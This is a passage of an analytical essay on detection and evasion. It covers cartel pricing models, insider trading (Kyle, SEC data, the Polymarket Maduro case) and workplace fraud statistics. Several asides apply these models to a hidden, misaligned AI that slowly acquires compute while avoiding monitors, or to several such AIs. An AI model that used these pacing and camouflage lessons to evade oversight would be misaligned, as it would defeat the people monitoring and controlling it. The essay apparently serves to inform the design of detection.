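Whether slowness protects the cartel depends on what its customers compare the price with. A customer who compares each price only with the last one may never notice that twenty small rises have added up to a large one. Once the price stops rising, this customer sees no change, even though the overcharge is then at its largest. A customer who knew the competitive price could add up the overcharges, as the nuclear accountants add up losses. A company that checked an AI's use of compute only against the previous month's could miss a slow increase in the same way.

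Customers may well pay attention to both. Harrington could not solve that case in general, so he computed price paths for different mixtures of the two. In a typical path, with a weight of 15% on the level, the price rises gradually, overshoots and then declines to its long-run value. The gradual initial rise is therefore a more robust prediction than the claim that the price never falls.

### What the rises of real cartels show

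To decide between the two versions, Harrington looked at the recorded prices of cartels in citric acid, graphite electrodes and bromine. In all three, the price rose over many periods, at least at first. He knew of no evidence for the jump and decline that the model predicts when detection depends only on the price level, and inferred that the price level is not the main reason cartels are detected.

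Documents from other cases confirm that cartels planned gradual price rises. Harrington (2006), in *The Anatomy of a Cartel Price Path*, describes a November 1992 meeting at which choline chloride producers agreed on prices up to January 1994, rising about 10% at a time. A cartel of district heating pipe producers planned to raise prices by 30% over two years.

The reason cartels raise prices slowly is less certain. Harrington lists two explanations besides the fear of detection. Large industrial buyers may resist a sudden increase, and the firms may not know how high a price they can all stick to until they try. Either could make prices rise gradually even if nobody were looking for cartels.

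Better evidence that cartels feared detection is that some risked losing sales to avoid it. *Price Staggering in Cartels* (Gerlach and Nguyen, 2019) reports that the documents in 29 of 41 European Commission cases from 2002 to 2007 describe members raising their prices one after another instead of together. The firm that went first could lose sales to the others, and several cartels accepted this risk so that their decisions would look independent.

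Even if cartels raise prices slowly because they fear detection, the slow rises are evidence of what cartels believe about detection, not necessarily of how it happens. A cartel could spend years raising prices slowly to avoid a check that nobody carries out. Harrington chooses a broad class of functions for φ and defends it as a plausible description of how cartel members see their risk, rather than deriving φ from the behaviour of customers or investigators.

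The model also assumes that customers remember only one previous price, because a longer history would have made the mathematics far more complicated. The cartel therefore never faces a test based on its prices over many periods. The model does not separate suspicion from proof either, since every discovery leads to a conviction.

The way many cases begin also has little to do with how fast the price rises. Harrington cites a study of 49 American price-fixing cases, 13 of which were detected through complaints from customers or government agencies. The US Antitrust Division mostly followed up leads from unhappy customers, disgruntled employees and witnesses in other investigations. Raising prices more slowly also can't protect a cartel from a confession by one of its members, and many countries have since introduced leniency programmes, under which the first firm to confess escapes some or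 all of the government's penalties.

### Penalties that reach back

An offender's best speed also depends on how much past offences affect the chance of detection and the penalty. *Time and Punishment* (Davis, 1988) models a criminal who could go on offending forever. As Harrington summarises it, the penalty is fixed and the chance of detection depends only on the current level of crime. Past offences therefore affect neither, and because every period is the same, the criminal's best policy is to offend at a constant rate.

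Davis's main point is that a higher crime rate shortens the expected time until detection, so the criminal must discount the income from crime more heavily. Suppose that a thief takes £100 a month, faces a 1% chance of discovery each month and, for simplicity, pays no fine. The present value of the thefts is roughly £100 divided by the sum of the monthly discount rate and the chance of discovery. This is about £9,100 for a patient thief with a discount rate of 0.1%, and about £1,700 for an impatient thief with a rate of 5%. If the chance of discovery doubles to 2%, the patient thief loses nearly half of this value and the impatient thief only a seventh. Patient offenders thus have more reason to slow down if doing so lowers the chance of discovery. Davis also concluded that a higher chance of detection is more likely to deter crime than a comparable increase in penalties.

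*Understanding Tax Evasion Dynamics* (Engel and Hines, 1999) models taxpayers whose chance of an audit depends on how much income they hide this year. An auditor who finds evasion also examines the previous year. Taxpayers with a clean record risk only this year's penalty, so they evade a lot. The following year, they risk penalties for two years of evasion, which gives them more reason to be honest. Evasion may rise and fall for a few years before settling below its initial level.

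Their data on American taxpayers from 1947 to 1993 fit this account. Evasion was higher in years when past evasion was small relative to current tax bills, and fines after audits rose with both past and current evasion. They estimated that evasion was 42% lower on average than it would have been if taxpayers had not worried about auditors examining earlier years. This figure depends on their model, and the data are national totals, which cannot show what individual taxpayers were thinking.

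An audit that settles a taxpayer's past evasion also removes this restraint, because the taxpayer then has less to lose from evading again. In a review of research on tax audits, Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) note that models of this kind do not clearly predict whether an audit will deter later evasion or encourage it.

Evasion falls for the same reason that the price falls in Harrington's model of detection by level. Past offences accumulate into a liability, and the offender becomes more careful as the liability grows. Stored records, such as tax returns, invoices or the logs of an AI system, make this liability possible.

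In the version where only price changes matter, damages limit how high the cartel finally goes. At the long-run price P*, the extra profit from a slightly higher price equals the expected cost of the extra damages:

π′(P*) = κ × x′(P*), where κ = γδφ₀ / (1 − δβ(1 − φ₀))

Here φ₀ is the chance of discovery at a constant price, and κ is the expected cost today of doing another £1 of harm. The monopoly overcharge is the difference between the monopoly price and the competitive price. With Harrington's figures (φ₀ = 1%, β = 0.95 and γ = 1), an impatient cartel with a discount factor of 0.75 has a κ of about 2.5p and takes 97% of the monopoly overcharge. A patient cartel with a discount factor of 0.99 takes somewhat less, 83%, because damages that it may have to pay much later still matter to it, which raises its κ to about 14p.

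A fixed fine has no effect on the long-run price. Once the price has settled, a very small increase hardly changes the chance of discovery, and the fine is the same at every price. A large enough fine can slow the rise or stop the cartel from forming, but a cartel that does form will eventually charge the monopoly price. Shutting down a misaligned AI resembles a fixed fine, because the penalty is the same however much the AI has taken. Confiscating what it has taken would work more like damages.

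Patience also works in the opposite direction, by helping firms sustain higher prices. Each member of a cartel is tempted to undercut the others for a quick profit, and patient firms resist this more easily. Harrington (2004), in *Cartel pricing dynamics in the presence of an antitrust authority*, added this temptation to the model. The price still rises gradually, but the firms sometimes have to lower it later to keep everyone in the agreement. Levenstein and Suslow's *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, a study of more than 500 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, found that cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high, presumably because firms then cared less about future profits. So the evidence that patience helps cartels last is partly about loyalty among members rather than hiding from outsiders.

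### Prices that are too steady

The earlier model assumed how the risk of detection responds to price. Harrington and Chen (2006), in *Cartel pricing dynamics with cost variability and endogenous buyer detection*, instead modelled what makes customers suspicious. The customers don't know how a cartel would behave and aren't looking for one, but they have a rough idea of how much the price usually changes and become suspicious when recent changes look unlikely.

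To measure this, the model divides the likelihood of the recent price changes by the highest likelihood that any changes could have had. The result, L, is 1 when the price does exactly what customers expect and close to 0 when it does something very strange. In the main version, the chance of discovery per period is

0.05 + 0.45 × (1 − L)²

If earlier price changes matched customers' expectations, a new change that also matches them carries a 5% chance of discovery. The chance rises to 12% if the new change is one standard deviation away from expectations, and to 39% if it is two standard deviations away.

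The simulated firms compete for 40 periods and then form a cartel. The price climbs steadily at first, largely regardless of the firms' costs. In one run it rises to the monopoly level while costs are falling. Customers get used to the increases and begin to expect more, so the gradual rise changes the baseline they use to judge it. The faster they adjust, the faster the cartel raises the price. The price can also climb faster when costs are more volatile, because large price changes then seem normal.

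After the climb, the cartel's price follows costs again, but slowly. Competing firms in the model pass on a change in costs at once, whereas the cartel spreads it over several periods to avoid sudden price changes. In the main version, the variance of the cartel's price changes is about a twelfth of the variance under competition. The fraction is about a seventeenth when costs are less volatile and about an eighth when they are more volatile.

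The customers in the model never notice this, because they look only for changes that are too large. Someone who tested for changes that are too small would notice, since smoothing the price to pass the customers' test makes its variance unusually low. Suppose the variance is a twelfth of the normal level, the price changes are independent and follow a bell curve, and the monitor knows the normal variance exactly. Four price changes would then give a better than 90% chance of detection, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. A real monitor would need more, because the cartel's sluggish price changes are not independent and nobody knows the normal variance so precisely.

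Low price variance is a reason to look more closely for collusion, as the smooth returns in Bernard Madoff's investment fraud should have been, but it is not a reliable sign by itself. Harrington and Chen cite one study that found lower price variance under collusion and another with mixed results. Cartels that fall into occasional price wars can have more variable prices than competing firms. Some cartels may keep prices rigid for reasons unrelated to detection, such as giving members less reason to lie to one another about their costs.

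Regular timing can also be a sign of collusion. In his 2006 lecture, Harrington describes a study of price announcements for six vitamins between 1970 and 2001. While the cartels were active, a new announcement became more likely the longer it had been since the last one. At other times, the researchers found no significant relationship.

Share prices on the Nasdaq stock exchange moved in eighths of a dollar, but dealers avoided quoting the odd eighths. Harrington notes that scholars spotted this suspicious pattern, not the people who traded there every day. The dealers paid about $1 billion to settle the case without admitting guilt.

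### How long cartels stay undiscovered

None of these models measures how often real cartels get caught. The usual estimate comes from *Price Fixing* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991), which used the lifespans of cartels that the US Department of Justice had prosecuted. It put the chance that federal authorities indict a price-fixing cartel in a given year at no more than 13% to 17%.

If the chance of indictment is 15% a year, a cartel has a 44% chance of avoiding indictment for five years (0.85⁵) and a 20% chance of avoiding it for ten. Across the full range of the estimate, these chances are 39–50% and 16–25%.

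However, the estimate comes entirely from cartels that the authorities discovered. Harrington and Wei's *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* showed that this selection can bias the estimate in either direction. Cartels that are easy to discover are over-represented, and since discovery ends them early, they make cartels in general look shorter-lived than they are. Unstable cartels are under-represented because many collapse before anyone notices them, which makes cartels look longer-lived than they are. If every cartel had the same chances of discovery and collapse, the average lifespan would not be biased. Allowing for the differences between cartels, Harrington and Wei estimated that a cartel has a 17% chance of ending each year.

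That is the chance of the cartel ending for any reason, and so is the original 15%. A cartel can end because the authorities discover it or because its members fall out, and researchers cannot separate these causes using the lifespans of discovered cartels. The 15% is therefore an upper limit on the yearly chance of discovery. Harrington admits that he also mistook it for the chance of being caught.

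The difference is large. Each row of this table fits a 15% yearly chance of ending, if discovery is equally likely whether a cartel is still active or has just collapsed:

| Yearly chance of discovery | Yearly chance of collapse | Share of cartels ever discovered | Chance of ten undiscovered years for a cartel that doesn't collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | all | 20% |
| 5% | 11% | one third | 60% |
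| 1% | 14% | 7% | 90% |

The recorded lifespans alone give no reason to prefer one row over another, but opinions from outside these data favour the lower rows. Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* reports that, in most published views, authorities uncover between 10% and 33% of cartels. If those views are right, the yearly chance of discovery is about 1.5–5%, and a cartel that held together would have a 60–86% chance of going ten years without being caught.

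## Insider traders who spread out their orders

An insider trader buys or sells shares using valuable information that the public doesn't have. Like a cartel, an insider can earn more by acting on a larger scale, but larger orders attract more notice. They also move the price, even if nobody suspects a crime, and that alone gives insiders a reason to spread out their trades.

### A single round of trading

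*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a market with three kinds of participant. An insider knows what a share will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random, for reasons unrelated to its value. Market makers take the other side of every trade and see only the total of all the orders, not who placed them.

The public expects the share to be worth p₀. Its true value v follows a bell curve around p₀ with standard deviation S. The noise traders' net order u averages zero and has standard deviation σ. The insider, who knows v but not u, orders x shares. The market makers then see x + u and set the price at their best estimate of v. A large total might mean that the insider has good news, so they raise the price in proportion:

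p = p₀ + λ(x + u)

Here λ is the amount by which each extra share ordered raises the price. The insider expects to pay p₀ + λx, so her expected profit is

(v − p₀ − λx) × x

A larger order earns the margin on more shares but also narrows the margin. Her profit is highest at x = (v − p₀)/(2λ), where her own order moves the price halfway to the true value. The market makers expect her to behave this way, and competition among them leaves them with no profit on average. Only one value of λ fits both conditions, and it gives the insider's expected profit, averaged over everything the share might be worth:

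λ = S/(2σ), expected profit = ½Sσ

Suppose the public values a share at £100, S is £10 and σ is 10,000 shares. Each share ordered then raises the price by 0.05p. An insider who knows the share is worth £110 orders 10,000 shares, expecting to pay £105 each and make £50,000. If she ordered 5,000 or 15,000 shares, she would expect to make only £37,500.

The insider's profit is proportional to σ, the amount of random trading. If σ doubles, the market makers react half as strongly to each share, so she can order twice as many at the same price and earn twice as much. Kyle describes the noise traders as providing camouflage, because their trades hide hers, much as measurement error at a nuclear plant hides theft.

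### Why trading gradually pays twice as much

Kyle then divided the same trading day into many rounds, keeping the total amount of random trading the same. The insider now buys a little in each round. As the rounds get shorter and trading becomes continuous, her expected profit rises to Sσ, double the profit from a single round. In the example, it rises from £50,000 to £100,000.

Part of the reason is that she now pays a different price for each share, from little more than £100 for the first to nearly £110 for the last. But the market makers also react twice as strongly to each share (λ is now S/σ), so pushing the price from £100 to £110 takes only 10,000 shares at an average of £105. That earns her £50,000, the same as the single order. The other £50,000 comes from the noise traders, whose random orders keep pushing the price away from £110 during the day. She can trade on each new gap,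 which she couldn't do if she had placed a single order in the morning.

An insider profits more when the information stays secret for longer, but the profit grows only with the square root of the time. If random trading continues at the same pace for four times as long, its standard deviation doubles, and so does the insider's profit. The same square-root limit applies to a thief facing a cumulative test.

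Kyle's insider trades slowly to limit how much she moves the price. The model includes no one trying to catch her and no penalty, so she has no legal reason to slow down. By the end of the day the price has reached the true value, revealing all of her information, whereas a single round of trading would have revealed only half. Every share she buys moves the price a little, so no order is small enough to go unnoticed.

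The insider also tends to trade in the same direction round after round, whereas noise traders' orders in one round are unrelated to their orders in the next. The market makers can't use this pattern to single her out because they see only total orders, but someone with a list of trades by account could.

### Rivals who know the same secret

The insider can wait because nobody else knows what she knows. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) models several traders who have the same information. If one of them waits, the others buy and drive up the price, so the one who waited loses profit to them.

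The effect appears even in a market with two rounds. With the figures above, a lone insider buys about 4,700 shares in the first round and expects to buy about 5,900 in the second. Two rival insiders together buy about 8,000 shares in the first round and expect to buy about 6,600 in the second. The lone insider's first-round trading removes 31% of the market makers' uncertainty about the share's value (measured as a variance), compared with 56% for the pair. The lone insider expects to earn about £62,000, and the pair expect to earn about £57,000 between them.

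As trading becomes more frequent, the lone insider's profit grows towards £100,000, while the rivals' combined profit shrinks towards zero because, in the limit, they reveal everything they know immediately. The rivals would earn more if they all agreed to wait, but each would be tempted to trade first, like a cartel member who undercuts the others. Several hidden AIs that wanted the same compute could face the same problem.

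Kyle's insider is risk-neutral, so she cares only about her average profit. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Risk aversion, imperfect competition, and long-lived information*, found that an insider who dislikes risk uses up her information quickly even without competitors, because future prices depend on random orders, which make postponed profits less certain.

### What insiders do when legal risk changes

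*Legal Risk and Insider Trading* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2024) adds a regulator to a model like Kyle's. The regulator looks for abnormal trading, and a convicted insider pays a penalty. The insider responds by trading less and spreading her trades more evenly over time. Without legal risk, she would trade more intensely as the public announcement approached, so spreading her trades out means making some of them earlier.

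To test this, they collected data by hand on more than 6,500 trades in 975 firms from 530 investigations by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) between 1995 and 2018. Most of these insiders had little time to spread out their trades, because their information lost its value once the company announced it. The median insider placed two trades over two weeks, made about $95,000 and paid about $160,000 in penalties. Penalties rose with profits, so they resembled the damages in Harrington's cartel model more than his fixed fine.

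Researchers can't observe how much risk an insider perceives, so Kacperczyk and Pagnotta used two events that changed it. In 2014, a US appeals court narrowed insider trading law in *United States v. Newman and Chiasson*, which lowered the risk mainly for people who had received their information through social connections rather than directly. Preet Bharara's tenure as US Attorney for the Southern District of New York raised the perceived risk, because he became known for prosecuting insiders aggressively and successfully. For this event, they compared insiders in his district with insiders in other districts.

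After the court ruling, the dollar volume of people trading on second-hand information rose by 31% of a standard deviation. During Bharara's tenure, insiders in his district cut their share of trading by 67% on the study's normalised measure. They also became more selective, acting on information whose value was higher by 20% of a standard deviation. In both tests, insiders traded earlier when the risk was higher, but only the result for the court ruling was statistically significant.

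The evidence that insiders trade less when they fear prosecution is therefore stronger than the evidence that they spread out their trades, but it comes only from people the SEC investigated. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta argue that this understates the response, since traders who ignore legal risk are more likely to be investigated. They checked the cases that exchanges, brokers and industry regulators had referred to the SEC, presumably because the trading looked unusual, and found that even these insiders had responded to both changes.

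### How much insider trading goes undetected

Investigated cases can't show how many insiders escape. Patel and Putniņš (2021), in *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?*, estimated that number from 453 US prosecutions for trading ahead of company announcements made between 1996 and 2016. Of these, 365 involved mergers and acquisitions and 88 involved quarterly earnings.

Their method, detection-controlled estimation, uses two equations. One gives the chance that someone traded illegally before an announcement, and the other the chance that the authorities detected and prosecuted any such trading. The data show only prosecutions, which require both. To separate the two chances, the method needs variables that affect only one of them. For example, the number of prosecutions in the following year is some indication of how hard the authorities were working, but an insider couldn't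 have known it when deciding whether to trade. Patel and Putniņš fitted both equations at once to all the announcements, including those that led to no prosecution.

| | Mergers and acquisitions | Earnings announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Share with insider trading | 19.8% (16.2–22.8%) | 5.1% (3.1–8.9%) |
| Chance of detection and prosecution | 13.8% (12.0–15.8%) | 14.3% (11.1–16.6%) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which allow for sampling error but not for the possibility that the equations are wrong. The paper's own figures also leave some doubt about the detection rate. Prosecutions followed 5.4% of the mergers, so if insiders traded before 19.8% of them, more than one in four of those cases led to prosecution, not one in seven. The model predicts fewer merger prosecutions than there actually were, and its detection rate is an average over all mergers, whether or not anyone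 traded illegally. An independent check provides only weak support, because the yearly number of informal SEC inquiries has a correlation of about 0.3 with the estimated amount of insider trading, which could easily arise by chance in 21 years of data. The safest conclusion is that most insider trading goes unpunished.

The study supports Kyle's point about camouflage, since insider trading was more likely in more actively traded shares. Detection was more likely when returns and volumes were abnormal just before the announcement, and when regulators had larger budgets. A colleague can report insider trading even when no trade is unusually large. Patel and Putniņš estimate that the SEC's whistleblower rewards, which began in 2010, roughly tripled the chance of detection for trading ahead of earnings.

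These chances apply to a single announcement. If an insider faced an independent 14% risk each time, the chance of remaining undetected would be 47% after five announcements and 22% after ten. In practice the risks are not independent, because an investigator can compare one trade with another.

### Looking for traders instead of trades

Searches for insider trading usually start from the news. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, runs a surveillance system called SONAR that flags abnormal prices and trading activity and matches them with company filings. Activity is compared with how the share normally trades, so a small order in a heavily traded share will rarely be flagged.

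Such a search can find more in some markets than in others. *Chasing Private Information* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2016) examined 3,586 known insider trades and found that signs of informed trading were generally weaker in the stock market than in the market for options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price. A study by professors at New York University and McGill University, reported in Fortune (2014), found abnormal options trading in the month before about a quarter of 1,859 deals. Patel and Putniņš caution that rumours and correct guesses could account for some of this. Abnormal volume is a reason to investigate a deal, but it doesn't identify an insider.

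Regulators can also start from the trader and ask which accounts keep buying before good news. Suppose that a market has a million accounts and 300 takeovers a year. Suppose also that an innocent account has a 1 in 10,000 chance of buying the target's shares in the week before any particular announcement. About 100 innocent accounts will then have bought ahead of each takeover, and one more buyer won't stand out. Over a year, repeated good timing quickly becomes rare:

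| Takeovers that an account bought ahead of | Innocent accounts that do so in a year |
|---|---|
| at least 1 | about 30,000 |
| at least 2 | about 440 |
| at least 3 | about 4 |
| at least 4 | about one every 30 years |

This calculation doesn't depend on the number of shares. An insider who cuts each trade to a fifth of its size is harder to find by searching for unusual volume, but needs to trade on five times as many takeovers to earn the same amount. Each takeover adds to the insider's trading record, which makes the insider easier to find by searching for unusual timing.

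The search also removes the camouflage in Kyle's model, which works only because market makers can't tell who placed each order. Brokers keep records of who did, so investigators can discover past conduct by searching those records later (look-back detection). A trade that raised no alarm at the time can become evidence years later, when a similar one turns up.

Real investors don't trade at random, so the figures for innocent investors would be higher than those in the table. Some funds specialise in predicting takeovers and will buy shares before many of them. Investigators can separate skill from inside knowledge partly by looking at the trader's unsuccessful bets, since a speculator also buys shares in companies that nobody bids for. They can also ask whether the trader knew someone who worked on the deals.

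An exchange that knows who its traders are can detect insider trading from even a single tiny trade. Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on future events, suspended three political candidates for betting on their own elections. CryptoPotato's *US Soldier Charged With Using Classified Intel to Win $400K on Polymarket* reports that two of them had placed trades worth less than $100 each, which were too small for a search for unusual volume to find.

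### Bets on the capture of Nicolás Maduro

In April 2026, US prosecutors brought a case against Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a master sergeant in the US Army's special forces. They allege that he used classified information to bet quickly and on a large scale on Polymarket, another such exchange. He has not been convicted, and the following account is based on the government's allegations.

Van Dyke learned of the plan to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, around 8 December 2025, when he joined the team preparing it. According to Popular Information's *Polymarket celebrates insider trading scandal*, he opened an account on 26 December and put about $35,000 into it. US forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026. According to Justice Department figures in i24NEWS's *US soldier charged over Polymarket betting tied to Venezuela operation* (2026), Van Dyke had placed about 13 bets totalling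 $33,034 on events such as US forces entering Venezuela or Maduro losing power, and he made a profit of $409,881, about twelve times his stake.

He had no reason to be patient once the operation was about to begin, because his information would be worthless as soon as the news broke. He bet for about eight days, through a new account, on a narrow set of related outcomes. A search that starts from the news and looks back for abnormal trading should find bets like these.

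The indictment traces the scrutiny to press and social media reports of unusual trading in Maduro-related contracts. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, however, wrote that the company had flagged the bets and referred them to the authorities. Popular Information points out that the indictment doesn't mention Polymarket's internal systems. Both accounts could be true, but Polymarket has a commercial interest in saying that it flagged the bets itself.

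Van Dyke then allegedly tried to hide his connection to the bets. By that point others were already discussing the trades, and Polymarket cooperated with the investigation. Prosecutors unsealed the indictment on 23 April, 110 days after the operation. In late August, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (Tupikova, 2026) still described him as charged.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, sued him on the day of the indictment. It was the regulator's first insider-trading case over bets of this kind. Mondaq's *Emerging Federal Enforcement Priorities Signal Risk To Prediction Market Users* notes that courts have not settled whether commodity trading law covers such bets. Prosecutors who find an insider on a prediction market may therefore still have to establish which law the bets broke.

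## Workplace fraud and the Madoff scheme

Unlike an insider trader, who has to act before the news breaks, an employee who steals from an employer usually has no deadline and can take a small amount every month for years. Records of workplace fraud give limited evidence of whether slow thieves last longer than fast ones, because they include only thieves who were caught and rarely show the amount taken each month.

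### Longer frauds cost more, but not because they are slow

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of workplace fraud from 143 countries and territories. Investigators each described the largest case they had examined between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss was $104,000, and the median fraud lasted 12 months before discovery. A few very large cases pull the average loss up to $1.46 million.

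The first three columns of this table come from the study. The last is a rough calculation, which divides the median loss by the number of months in the middle of each range:

| Duration of the fraud | Share of cases | Median loss | Approximate loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months or less | 33% | $40,000 | $11,400 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 | $10,500 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 | $9,700 |
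| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 | $7,800 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 | $8,200 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 | $10,100 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 | $14,700 |
| Over 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 | $13,300 (if seven years is typical) |

The median loss in the last row is 28 times the one in the first, but this shows only that a fraud keeps costing money for as long as it continues, not that patient thieves do much better. If every thief took $10,000 a month, the table would look very similar, with losses of about $35,000 after three and a half months and $840,000 after seven years.

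If slower thieves lasted longer, the monthly loss should fall as the duration rises. It falls a little over the first two years and then rises again. The frauds in the last row would typically have had to last almost twelve years to cost only $7,800 a month. Using the middle of each range as the typical duration is a guess, and many investigators probably rounded durations to whole years. But if the typical fraud lasted until the end of its range, there would still be no sign of a decline, since the monthly loss would be between $6,700 and $8,900 for every range up to four years and $13,300 for the fifth year.

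### Who steals quickly

ACFE calls the loss per month the velocity of a fraud, and puts it at $9,400 overall. It also gives velocities for different kinds of thief:

| | Median loss | Median duration | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thief | $55,000 | 12 months | $4,600 |
| Two thieves | $125,000 | 12 months | $10,400 |
| Three or more | $324,000 | 12 months | $27,000 |
| Staff-level employee | $50,000 | 8 months | $6,300 |
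| Manager | $125,000 | 14 months | $8,900 |
| Owner or executive | $475,000 | 23 months | $20,700 |

Groups of three or more stole money almost six times as fast as people acting alone, yet their schemes lasted just as long. Owners and executives stole more than three times as fast as ordinary staff, and their schemes lasted nearly three times as long. Taken at face value, these figures contradict the claim that faster acquisition raises the chance of detection.

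The most likely explanation is authority. An executive can approve large payments that would look strange from a junior clerk, and fewer people can question them. In a hypothetical example, a clerk who steals $8,000 a month is caught after six months, and one who steals $4,000 a month after twelve. An executive who steals $24,000 a month is caught after eighteen months, and one who steals $12,000 a month after thirty-six. Within each job, halving the theft doubles the time until discovery. Someone who ignored job level would find that the two fastest thieves lasted 27 months on average and the two slowest only nine.

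Comparing types of fraud gives mixed evidence for the tradeoff. False expense claims were slow, costing $1,900 a month, and lasted 18 months, as the tradeoff would predict. Thefts of cash on hand were almost as slow, at $2,200 a month, but lasted only nine months. Financial statement fraud was the fastest, at $41,700 a month, yet also lasted the longest, at 24 months. However, ACFE measures that loss by the size of the misstatement in the accounts, which may be far more than anyone took.

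Each category's velocity is its median loss divided by its median duration, and the two medians can come from different cases. For example, if three frauds took $10,000 over 20 months, $60,000 over two months and $100,000 over ten months, the median loss would be $60,000 and the median duration ten months, which gives a velocity of $6,000 a month. The actual rates would be $500, $30,000 and $10,000 a month, with a median of $10,000.

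An average rate also hides changes in pace. A five-year fraud that averaged $14,000 a month may have begun at $1,000 and grown as the thief became more confident. If the thief was caught soon after the increase, the tradeoff would be strong, but a table of totals would show only a long and expensive fraud.

Each investigator reports only their largest case to ACFE, so a short fraud usually enters the data only if the thief took money quickly, whereas a long one can enter at a slower pace. This alone would make short frauds look faster than long ones, as a tradeoff would. The table shows little of this pattern, which is some evidence against a strong tradeoff across thieves as a group, though not against one for any particular thief.

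To measure the tradeoff, researchers would need the amount taken in each month of each fraud, the date of discovery and what led to it. They could then take the thieves still undiscovered after, say, a year and check whether those taking $20,000 a month were more likely to be caught in the thirteenth month than those taking $2,000. They would have to compare people with similar authority in organisations with similar controls. They would also need a way to find unreported frauds, such as detailed audits of randomly chosen accounts.

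Penalties may also give workplace thieves little reason to slow down. In ACFE's cases, 68% of the thieves lost their jobs, but 56% of the organisations recovered none of the money. Losing a job is like the fixed fine in Harrington's cartel model, because the penalty doesn't grow with the amount stolen.

### Colleagues notice different things

Tips led to the discovery of 43% of the frauds. Internal audit, the next most common source, found 15%, and automated transaction monitoring found only about 3%. Employees provided 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%.

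An alarm on an account responds to the amount missing, but a colleague may become suspicious for other reasons, such as an unfamiliar supplier or a manager who refuses to take holidays. According to ACFE, 84% of the thieves had shown at least one behavioural warning sign. However, investigators recorded these signs after they knew who was guilty, and plenty of honest people also skip their holidays, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many false alarms such signs would cause.

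Suppose that m people are in a position to notice a fraud, and that each has an independent chance q per month of noticing and reporting it. The monthly chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

When q is small, this is roughly mq. If a(r) is the hazard from alarms that respond to the amount taken, the total hazard per unit taken is roughly

a(r)/r + mq/r

Going slowly may reduce the first part, but it always increases the second, because the thief has to spend more months among the same colleagues. The next table leaves out the alarms and shows only the effect of tips, for a thief who wants $120,000 in total and colleagues who each have a 0.5% chance per month of noticing and reporting the theft:

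| Taken per month | Months needed | Undiscovered with 3 people able to notice | Undiscovered with 10 people able to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 12 | 83% | 55% |
| $5,000 | 24 | 70% | 30% |
| $2,000 | 60 | 41% | 5% |

Letting ten people see the relevant records instead of three would hardly affect a thief who finished within a few weeks, but it would reduce the chance of success for a thief who took five years from 41% to 5%. So tips are most dangerous to patient thieves, whom alarms based on the amount taken are least likely to catch.

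In reality, q probably rises somewhat with the amount, since larger thefts leave more to notice. A larger group of thieves also has more members who could talk, although an AI might not need accomplices.

Data on hotlines provide some evidence that tips reduce losses by shortening frauds. Organisations with a formal way to report fraud had a median loss of $100,000 and a median duration of 11 months, compared with $150,000 and 17 months in those without one. Dividing loss by duration gives about $9,000 a month in both groups, which suggests that organisations with hotlines lost less because they discovered the theft sooner, not because their thieves were more cautious. Organisations that set up hotlines may well have better controls in other ways too.

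Surveillance found frauds after a median of six months and automated monitoring after seven, compared with 12 months for tips and 24 for notification by the police. ACFE concludes that active monitoring finds fraud faster. The medians for automated systems could also be shorter because these systems tend to find a fraud early or never, leaving the rest for people to report later. Both explanations could be true, and the medians aren't enough to tell them apart.

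People close to a fraud also help expose it in large companies. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied all reported frauds in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Detection relied more on employees, the media and industry regulators than on investors, auditors or the SEC. Access to information and the prospect of a reward both made people significantly more likely to blow the whistle.

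### The frauds that nobody reports

ACFE counted a case only if an investigator had finished examining it and was reasonably sure who was responsible. As with prosecuted cartels, this selection could make the median duration of 12 months too high or too low for workplace fraud as a whole.

This selection can also hide a strong tradeoff. Imagine two groups of thieves who all stop after 24 months if nobody has discovered them. The fast thieves face a hazard of 10% a month and the slow thieves 1%:

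| | Share discovered | Average time to discovery, among those discovered |
|---|---|---|
| Fast thieves | 92% | 8 months |
| Slow thieves | 21% | 12 months |

Stealing slowly cuts the hazard of discovery to a tenth and lets nearly four in five thieves escape. Yet researchers who saw only the discovered cases would find a difference of just four months between fast and slow thieves. Those records omit the slow thieves who escaped, who provide the best evidence for the tradeoff.

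To estimate how much fraud goes undetected, researchers need a group in which nearly all of it was eventually detected. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the former clients of Arthur Andersen, an auditing firm that collapsed. The firm had audited about a fifth of large US public companies, including the energy company Enron, whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. After the collapse, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to examine the old accounts closely. Journalists and investors were also looking for other frauds like Enron's.

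Dyck and colleagues looked at frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Suppose that a fraction f of companies had committed fraud, whoever audited them, and that the usual chance of detection is c. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients, then:

share exposed at other companies = f × c

share exposed at former Andersen clients = f

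Dividing the first by the second gives c, even if f is unknown. For example, the published figures imply that about 14.4% of the 353 former Andersen clients had to correct misleading accounts during this period, compared with 4.9% of the 2,404 other companies. Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives a detection rate of 34%.

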